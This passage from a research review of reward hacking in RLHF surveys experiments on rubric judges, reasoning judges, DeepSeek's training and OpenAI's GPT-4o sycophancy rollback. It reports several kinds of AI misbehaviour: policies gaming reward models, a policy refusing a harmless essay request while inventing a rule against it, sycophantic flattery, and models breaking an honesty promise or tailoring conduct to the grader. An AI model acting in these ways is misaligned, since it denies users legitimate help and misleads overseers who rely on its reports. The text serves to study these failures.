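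The same method would be harder to use for long RLHF runs on language. A discriminator rewards resemblance to human work, which is a reasonable goal for an accompanist. But if an assistant learned to write better answers than those in the data, the discriminator would penalise them for being unlike the data. The discriminator in the music study doesn't take the melody as input, so it scores only whether the chords sound natural. A similar discriminator for language could stop a policy from drifting into strange habits, but it couldn't identify which of two natural answers is more helpful.

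### Whether fresh labels are enough

If developers can correct a reward model whenever the policy exploits it, they may not need a robust one. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI argues that online training gives the reward model a chance to recover if people recognise the exploit, but that the policy may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people as well. FAR.AI's evidence on speed comes from Go, where an attacker that started from random weights learned to win decisively with 0.3% as much training time as the ordinary version of KataGo had received, and 6% as much as the version hardened against attack.

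The opposing view is that an online reward model only has to be accurate on average about the current policy's answers, and only until the next labels arrive. On this view, poor robustness is a problem of sample efficiency, meaning the developer needs more labels for the same improvement. Larger models have tended to learn more from each label, and developers have strong commercial reasons to continue that trend.

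The AlpacaFarm results support the first part of this argument. The fourth round's reward models were still not robust, but policies trained on them were much better than policies trained on the first round's. The evidence on larger models is less encouraging, because gold reward peaked much sooner for an 8-billion-parameter policy than for a 4-billion one when they were trained against Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge. If that pattern held, a developer would have to relabel about two and a half times as often for the larger policy.

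The number of labels needed depends on how far each correction generalises. If a few labelled examples teach the reward model to reject a whole family of exploits, the number should grow slowly as the run gets longer. If people have to label every variation separately, it could grow exponentially, and the developer might do better to drop the reward model and have people score the policy's answers directly. The experiments in Go suggest the more pessimistic case, since nine rounds of adversarial training left KataGo's general weakness in place. The AlpacaFarm experiment is ambiguous. Its gains may have levelled off because the remaining exploits were hard to fix or because little gaming was left.

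Fresh labels also can't correct an error the raters share. For instance, more labels from Ziegler and colleagues' raters would only have reinforced the summariser's habit of copying. This limit will matter more as policies are trained on tasks that people find hard to judge.

People also disagree about whether a period of gaming does lasting harm. The optimistic view is that the policy wastes some training on an exploit, then stops using it once the reward model improves. The more worrying possibility is that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly has effects on the policy that later training doesn't remove. Instead of unlearning the behaviour, the policy might learn to show it only where the corrected reward model misses it.

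Gaming can also do lasting damage of a simpler kind. The AlpacaFarm policies that continued training from one round to the next became repetitive and stopped improving, with no evidence that they were hiding anything. Beigi and colleagues found that training a model to game coding tasks also made it more sycophantic, so correcting an exploit on one task may leave related behaviors on others. Neither experiment tested whether a policy can conceal an old exploit from an updated reward model.

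To reduce this risk, FAR.AI proposes periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and training it again with the updated reward model, so that the final policy never learns from rewards that the earlier reward model gave by mistake. The reward model then only has to prevent the same exploit from working repeatedly. Comparing the policies trained on the old and new reward models might also reveal exploits that nobody had noticed.

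The best AlpacaFarm policies started over in every round, which is an extreme version of this proposal, and their success is good evidence for it. Returning only to the last checkpoint before gaming began would waste less training, but the developer would have to know when the gaming began.

### How many labelling rounds a more robust reward model saves

Developers can update the reward model and also make it more robust, so that it needs replacing less often. If a run needs $N$ steps and each reward model stays reliable for $T$ steps, the developer needs about $N/T$ rounds of labelling.

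Suppose a run needs 2,400 steps and an ordinary reward model lasts 80, roughly the best training length with human preferences in the Adv-RM study. Suppose also that a more robust one lasts three times as long, as Bukharin and colleagues claim for their adversarial training method. Each round of updating the reward model uses 1,000 comparisons, as in AlpacaFarm, and takes a week, as it did for Bai and colleagues.

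| | Reward model lasts 80 steps | Reward model lasts 240 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rounds | 30 | 10 |
| Comparisons | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Time | 30 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Training steps if the policy carries on | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Training steps if the policy starts over each round | 37,200 | 13,200 |

The last row assumes that the policy restarts training from the beginning with each new reward model and gets 80 or 240 steps further than it did with the previous one. Restarting uses a lot of compute when there are many rounds, so a longer-lasting reward model saves substantial compute as well as labels.

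Making the reward models more robust also takes more compute. Based on the figures in the Adv-RM study, ten hardened reward models would take 4,800 hours on A100 chips, against 960 for thirty ordinary ones. The extra 3,840 hours would save 20,000 comparisons, which is about 12 minutes of computing per comparison saved, or 38 cents at a hypothetical $2 per hour. A careful human comparison of two long answers probably costs more, so hardening would be worthwhile if people supply the labels. If a cheap judge model supplies them, frequent updates may be better.

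The calculation also assumes that every reward model lasts equally long. If corrections generalise well, each reward model should outlast the one before it. Suppose each lasts 50% longer. If the first lasts 80 steps, the developer then needs seven rounds to reach 2,400 steps. If the first lasts 240 steps, the developer needs five, so the more robust reward model saves two rounds instead of 20.

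## Rubrics, written reasoning and larger judges

Changing how a reward model judges might keep it reliable for longer, so developers would need to update it less often. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model, often called a judge, is a language model that gives its verdict as text. It can write out its reasoning first, or check the answer against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. Either method might be harder to game, because an answer that merely looks good should no longer earn a high score.

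### From criteria to a score

In a rubric reward, the judge decides whether an answer meets each of $m$ criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_m v_m}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion met and 0 if not. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric gives a weight of 3 to saying when to seek urgent care, 2 to explaining how to take a temperature and 2 to recommending fluids. An answer that says only when to seek urgent care scores 3/7, or 0.43. An answer that covers only temperature and fluids scores 4/7, or 0.57.

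With a rubric, developers can see which criteria a policy meets, which makes some gaming easier to spot. But the policy still trains against a proxy. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, and the rubric may omit or underweight something important.

### Telling excellent answers apart

In line with their theory, Zhang and colleagues designed the rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* to rank the best answers correctly. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers used it to score a pool of answers from other models and took the top two. GPT-4.1 then looked for what distinguished these two answers and revised the rubric to capture the difference. The full method repeated this with several pairs.

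One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20, though only one called for an urgent scan to confirm it. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for the scan and made some smaller changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with its group's average. GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against the criteria during training. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size.

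| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
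| Refined with four excellent pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Refinement helped in all three areas, and it worked better with excellent answers than with good ones. When the researchers trained for longer on the health and finance prompts, refining with better and more varied answers also reduced gaming.

On the health prompts, explicit rubrics needed more than one round of refinement to clearly outperform an ordinary reward model. An ordinary reward model trained on GPT-4.1's preferences produced a policy with a 26.8% win rate, better than the policy trained with unrefined rubrics and about level with the one trained with rubrics refined once on excellent answers.

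GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies. The researchers used one model for both tasks so that disagreements between two models wouldn't confuse the comparison. But a policy could then raise its win rate by exploiting GPT-4.1's preferences.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the judge's accuracy matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using the same rubrics and settings with two different judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in each subject.

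Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. In the medical run with the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The strong judge also allowed a longer run. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. By this measure, the strong judge at least doubled the useful length of the run and raised the best score, though the researchers trained only one policy with each judge.

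The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake as the weak one, about a seventh as often. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic. In a longer run, the model might therefore learn to exploit the same faults in the stronger judge, just later.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to give those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A margin of 100 steps makes this a rough guide in a run that peaks at step 200, but the training reward gave no warning in the weak-judge runs.

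### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. The same panel of frontier models compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

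The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. In a sample of 500 prompts, such criteria carried 90% of the rubric weight, and criteria for avoiding faults or getting facts right carried less than 9%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be misleading or bloated.

The weighted sum makes the problem worse, because a policy can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several easy extra ones, as in the fever example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria, which check whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained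 model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the starting model's answers to 300 cases and measuring the change in reward. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the trained policy's answers by 42% did not change the second score, so length was not the main cause of the decline.

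Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is a group of criteria, $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. If the three fever criteria form one group, both incomplete answers score zero. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost score. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the case-specific ones, both higher than with the ordinary sum. But 36.8 is still far below the starting model's 54.1.

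These results cast doubt on the apparent gain from a stronger judge, because Mahmoud and colleagues measured the turning point by HealthBench score, which a policy can raise while giving worse advice. The problem is less severe in creative and practical writing, where two judge models that compared answers without a rubric almost always preferred the rubric-trained policy to the starting model.

### Revising the rubric during training

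A rubric written before training can't cover every trick, so *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric as the policy changes. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer in advance. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with this reference. If the policy's answer meets a criterion only through a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that violates a prohibition gets a reward of zero. If there is no loophole, the judge writes a sharper criterion based on the most important difference in quality between the two answers.

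In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The reference answer was a commentary, so the judge could tell that the policy had used the wrong meaning of "script", and it added a rule against programming scripts. In another case, a criterion required detailed studies of how music affects plants, and the judge tightened it to at least two named studies.

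Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with the references. The variants differed in when their win rates turned down:

| Rubrics | Win rate against the reference answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Peaked around step 100, then fell |
| Fixed, with two general rules against gaming | Began to fall after about step 220 |
| Revised only to sharpen criteria | Peaked around step 200, then fell |
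| Revised only to close loopholes | Levelled off at a lower win rate |
| Revised in both ways | Still rising at step 300 |

The full method therefore gave at least three times as many useful training steps as fixed rubrics, and its final win rate of 47% was higher than any other variant reached. Further runs with three random seeds confirmed the late improvement. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy scored 10.7, against 2.0 with fixed rubrics. This is some of the clearest evidence that a better reward can lengthen useful training and raise peak performance.

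The gain took surprisingly few revisions, with the policy training on only about two rounds of revised rubrics for most prompts. A revised rubric had no effect until its prompt came up again, and each pass through the 9,000 prompts took about 94 steps.

The method relies heavily on the reference answers. Frontier models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about loopholes with references, but only 65.3% without them. Without references, the version that only closed loopholes also did worse than fixed rubrics on two of three benchmarks. Good references were easy to get because GPT-4.1 is far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter policy. A developer training the strongest model available has no better model to write them, and would probably need people or a lot of extra computing per answer.

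### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons can consider an answer as a whole, without a fixed list of criteria. Raychev and colleagues compared reasoning judges with judges that give only a verdict, using the story-writing task and the 32-billion-parameter gold model described earlier. They trained both kinds of judge, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between human-written stories. The reasoning judges matched the gold model's choices more often at every size.

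The order usually reversed when the judges were used to train policies. With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 Elo. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. These scores imply that the answer-only judge's policy would win about 71% of comparisons with the reasoning judge's policy when both are at their peaks, and that the reasoning judge's policy at its peak would beat its final version about 85% of the time.

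The researchers tested eight combinations of policy and judge size. The table shows how far ahead the policy trained with the answer-only judge was at its peak. Negative figures mean it was behind. All the figures come from a separate set of ratings that covers every run.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
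| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight, and its policies also lost less Elo after their peaks, an average of 60 compared with 130. The intervals account only for chance in the stored comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat could come out differently.

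The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the harm, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded a correct verdict whatever reasoning led to it. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize, but didn't test, that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that work on human stories but fail on a policy's unusual ones.

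The gold model may also have favoured the answer-only judges because it is itself an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family. When the researchers had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies' peaks, it chose the answer-only judge's policy 42 times, close to an even split. Human readers may therefore see no advantage.

### Rewarded refusals

Over longer runs, reasoning judges seemed at first to do much better. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on general instructions. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

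Policies gamed judges of every size that gave only a score. The training score rose to nearly the maximum of 9 while the gold score fell, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps.

One user asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change in order to succeed. A Llama-3.1-8B policy replied that the platform's rules forbade it to write text of any kind. It then added a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal as correct, and made up a rule banning this exact request. The researchers inspected 100 answers and consistently found the same strategy. Both the training judge and the gold judge gave these answers high scores.

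The gold reward curve for this run has no turning point, but a person who wanted the essay would call the run a complete failure. The researchers changed the gold judge's instructions several times, including adding rules against this trick, but the judge still gave the refusals high scores.

These runs may have looked so different from those of Raychev and colleagues because of how the judges were trained. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they used only reinforcement learning, as in the story-writing study, the gold score fell in the familiar way. Imitation may have given the small judges the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its skill, so that a trick learned against them also worked on the gold judge. Another possible reason is that the story-writing runs ended at about step 460, well before refusals became dominant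 in these runs.

Policies trained with judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer got higher scores from the gold judge than policies trained with judges that wrote about 200 or 40. Longer reasoning takes a lot of compute over a long run, because the judge has to reason about every answer the policy writes. The researchers used 32 A100 chips to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

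### Accuracy on fixed data

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Raychev and colleagues note that separate studies by Wen, Frick and Kim and their colleagues had already found that this can be a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. The newer experiments show that it can fail even among judges that learned from the same gold model. These are the results from Liu and colleagues, where 100 would be perfect agreement:

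| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

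The judge with the lowest agreement was one of the two whose policies kept improving by the gold standard, while the judge with the highest agreement was gamed by its policy. Adding rubrics raised agreement but did not prevent the decline. The rising gold scores came partly from the fake refusals, so none of these judges was safe in practice.

More training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of one reasoning judge during its training. A version that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later one that was right 82.3% of the time. They suggest that where a judge makes mistakes matters, as well as how many it makes.

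A short trial run would be a better test than a benchmark, but it could also mislead, since the refusals appeared only after hundreds of steps.

### Larger judges and simple tricks

Larger judges helped in both studies, as larger reward models did in the OpenAI experiments. Raychev and colleagues found that the peak of a 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 1488 Elo with an answer-only judge of the same size to 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Size helped less consistently with reasoning judges, where the peak was 1507 at 8 billion parameters and 1451 at 14 billion. Liu and colleagues found that larger score-only judges delayed gaming and raised the peak, but the policy gamed even the largest by the end of training.

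A judge much larger than the policy can work well over a short run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a 26-billion-parameter judge, which estimated the probability that each answer was correct without writing any reasoning. They used about 1,000 labelled answers to adjust these estimates so that, for example, answers rated 80% likely to be correct would be correct about 80% of the time. After 100 steps, the policy's accuracy had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% from training on the actual answers. The gap between the judge's estimates and the truth stayed stable throughout.

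That run used only 25,600 answers, and mathematics leaves less room for gaming than open-ended writing does. The judge was also less reliable on harder problems. On problems the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

Size doesn't reliably protect a judge against very simple tricks. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier work in which a single token fooled judge models. Exploits this short are especially dangerous in RLHF because a policy can find them by chance.

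Tricks learned against a small judge can also fool larger ones. The Llama policy that learned to refuse requests had trained against a judge with 4 billion parameters, yet its answers also fooled gpt-oss-120b. They also fooled GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A developer who relied on a larger judge to decide when to stop would have continued this run.

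## What developers do, and what longer runs do to the model

Most of the experiments so far trained policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Companies that train the largest models have more computing power and more to gain from longer runs, but they publish few details about their RLHF. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more than most, and it kept preference training short.

### DeepSeek's last 400 steps

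*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained to reason. The first, R1-Zero, received rewards only from rule-based checks, such as whether a mathematics answer matched the known one or a program passed its tests. It trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Performance was still improving late in the run, with a jump at step 8,200 when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length. DeepSeek restrained the policy very little, giving the KL penalty a weight of 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

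The second model, R1, also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, which rules can't check. Its final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because, it says, more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". As evidence, DeepSeek shows that the helpfulness reward model's score rose during training while the policy's performance on programming contest problems from Codeforces fell.

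If this stage kept the earlier batch size, its 400 steps used about 205,000 answers, some of them scored by rules. Tamber and colleagues used about 330,000 in their academic experiments. So a leading developer trained on preference rewards for no longer than some university researchers do, although it ran rule-based training for 26 times as many steps.

The reward model had the same architecture as R1, so it was presumably about as large as the policy. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised. The researchers dropped pairs with similar scores and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall. These steps should have reduced errors from noise, answer order and length, but DeepSeek still saw the policy game the reward model.

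The fall in Codeforces performance is an imperfect measure of the turning point, because the helpfulness reward model doesn't score programming contests. DeepSeek believes the policy was exploiting the reward model's faults, but it may instead have been losing some programming skill while its everyday answers kept improving. A more robust reward model would help if the policy was exploiting faults, but not necessarily if it was losing skill.

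For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it had seen policies game them in large-scale training, and it thought retraining them would take too many resources and be too complicated. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also favoured rules wherever possible. For other tasks, the report described a reward model trained on preferences and the reasoning behind them, which DeepSeek said helped reduce gaming in some tasks.

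### A policy that judges its own answers

By 2026 DeepSeek had replaced its ordinary reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a generative judge that uses rubrics to score answers on tasks that are hard to check. The judge is the policy itself, and DeepSeek uses RL to improve it at both writing answers and evaluating them. The company says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

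This arrangement may prevent one cause of early gaming, which is that a fixed judge can fall behind as the policy improves. This judge should improve with the policy. Its scores also change during training, which may make any one exploit less reliable. The same may have happened when Cooper updated its reward model at every step.

The drawback is that the judge probably shares the policy's blind spots. If the network has learned a false medical claim, it may both write the claim and mark it as correct. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The human annotations can correct such errors only if they cover those errors or the judge generalises from similar cases. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust", but supports this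 with an argument about the judge's reasoning rather than a measured turning point.

DeepSeek also changed what happens after RL. It trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single final model to imitate them, by minimising:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist, and $w_i$ is its weight. The final model writes its own answers and learns to give them the probabilities that the relevant specialist would. This step, called on-policy distillation, replaced a stage that mixed different kinds of RL.

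Distillation might avoid the kind of trade-off that appeared in R1. A specialist in conversation can lose programming skill without much harm if the final model learns programming from another specialist. Developers could also stop training each specialist at its own turning point. The final stage has no proxy reward, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to find new exploits, though the model can still copy any that the specialists learned.

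Other developers have made similar changes to their judges. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 critiques its own answers using rubrics and pairwise comparisons. For Kimi K3, a judge that works as an agent writes a rubric and then ranks the answers in a tournament. They note that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek says in its reports whether the judges' scores are calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their own judge's estimates using labelled answers.

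No developer has published a comparison of a robust and an ordinary reward model in otherwise identical runs at this scale. Comparing R1 with V4 doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because DeepSeek also changed the final training stage. The reports show that developers have redesigned training to limit gaming, but not how many extra steps the new judges allow.

### Feedback that favoured flattery

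Gaming was probably not the main problem in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

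The update did well in tests on fixed datasets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

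This can happen even when no reward model makes an error. Suppose a user describes a risky business plan, and the policy can answer candidly or with flattery. The primary signal scores the candid answer higher, while the feedback signal correctly predicts that users will prefer the flattering one.

| | Primary signal | User feedback | Total with 20% weight on feedback | Total with 40% weight on feedback |
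|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Once user feedback has more than 37.5% of the weight, training favours flattery. Making the feedback model resistant to gibberish or strange punctuation would not change this, because the flattering answer is ordinary text. The members of an ensemble trained on the same ratings would agree on that answer's score. Collecting fresh ratings wouldn't help, since users would approve of the flattering answer again.

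The user trial had a similar weakness. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly shared the bias of the new reward signal. An experiment that used those ratings as its gold reward might have found no turning point.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it could in principle have corrected for this shortcut by separating agreement from quality in the feedback signal, much as ODIN separates length from quality. That could have helped, but it would have required evidence of quality other than users' approval. OpenAI mainly responded by adding sycophancy tests and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

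OpenAI doesn't say how long the training run lasted, so the episode doesn't show whether stopping earlier would have prevented the problem. But if the combined reward did favour flattery, longer training would probably have made it worse.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A long run might also change the policy in a way that even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent. A policy can learn to do what users want, or to do whatever it expects the grader (any automated process that scores its answers, including a reward model) to reward. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, the two policies behave identically in training, so they earn the same reward. They may behave differently later, when the grader is absent or the policy is wrong about what the grader rewards.

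Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from gaming in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A simple game-playing program can exploit a faulty score without having any concept of reward. A language model is reward-seeking without gaming anything if it declines to cheat on a programming test only because it expects a grader to catch the cheating.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this tendency grows during training. They used checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's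 leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each authority preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate behaviour described in them.

The researchers measured the difference between the copies as:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model shows a behaviour after training on documents in which the grader rewards that behaviour and the other authority prefers the opposite. $p_2$ is the same rate after training on documents with the preferences reversed. A positive $\Delta$ means the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

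In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with $\Delta$ calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
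| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% figure was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so teaching it that the grader rewarded task completion didn't make it much less honest. Most of the effect came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred task completion. The late checkpoint could keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

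The researchers also tested three harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints favored the grader's preferred style more, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to the documents in general.

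Learning to game tests seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift its behaviour towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version.

### How far this applies to preference rewards

These experiments used a code grader in training that rewards checkable results. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They chose programming partly because its tasks often contain clear clues about how an answer will be graded, such as visible tests. A request for advice or a story contains fewer clues. A policy could learn that long, polite answers earn high rewards without learning that a reward model is scoring them.

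There is some evidence that models can use knowledge of learned reward models. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Marks and others used invented documents to teach a model what reward models score highly, and the model then behaved accordingly. But Marks and others taught the model this directly, so their study doesn't show that a model would learn it from a long RLHF run.

The trend may not appear in every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL with checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that RL alone isn't enough to produce the effect.

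Variety in the training tasks could be one reason for such differences. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that sufficiently varied training can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a quantitative framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Researchers may be able to use it to test such arguments.

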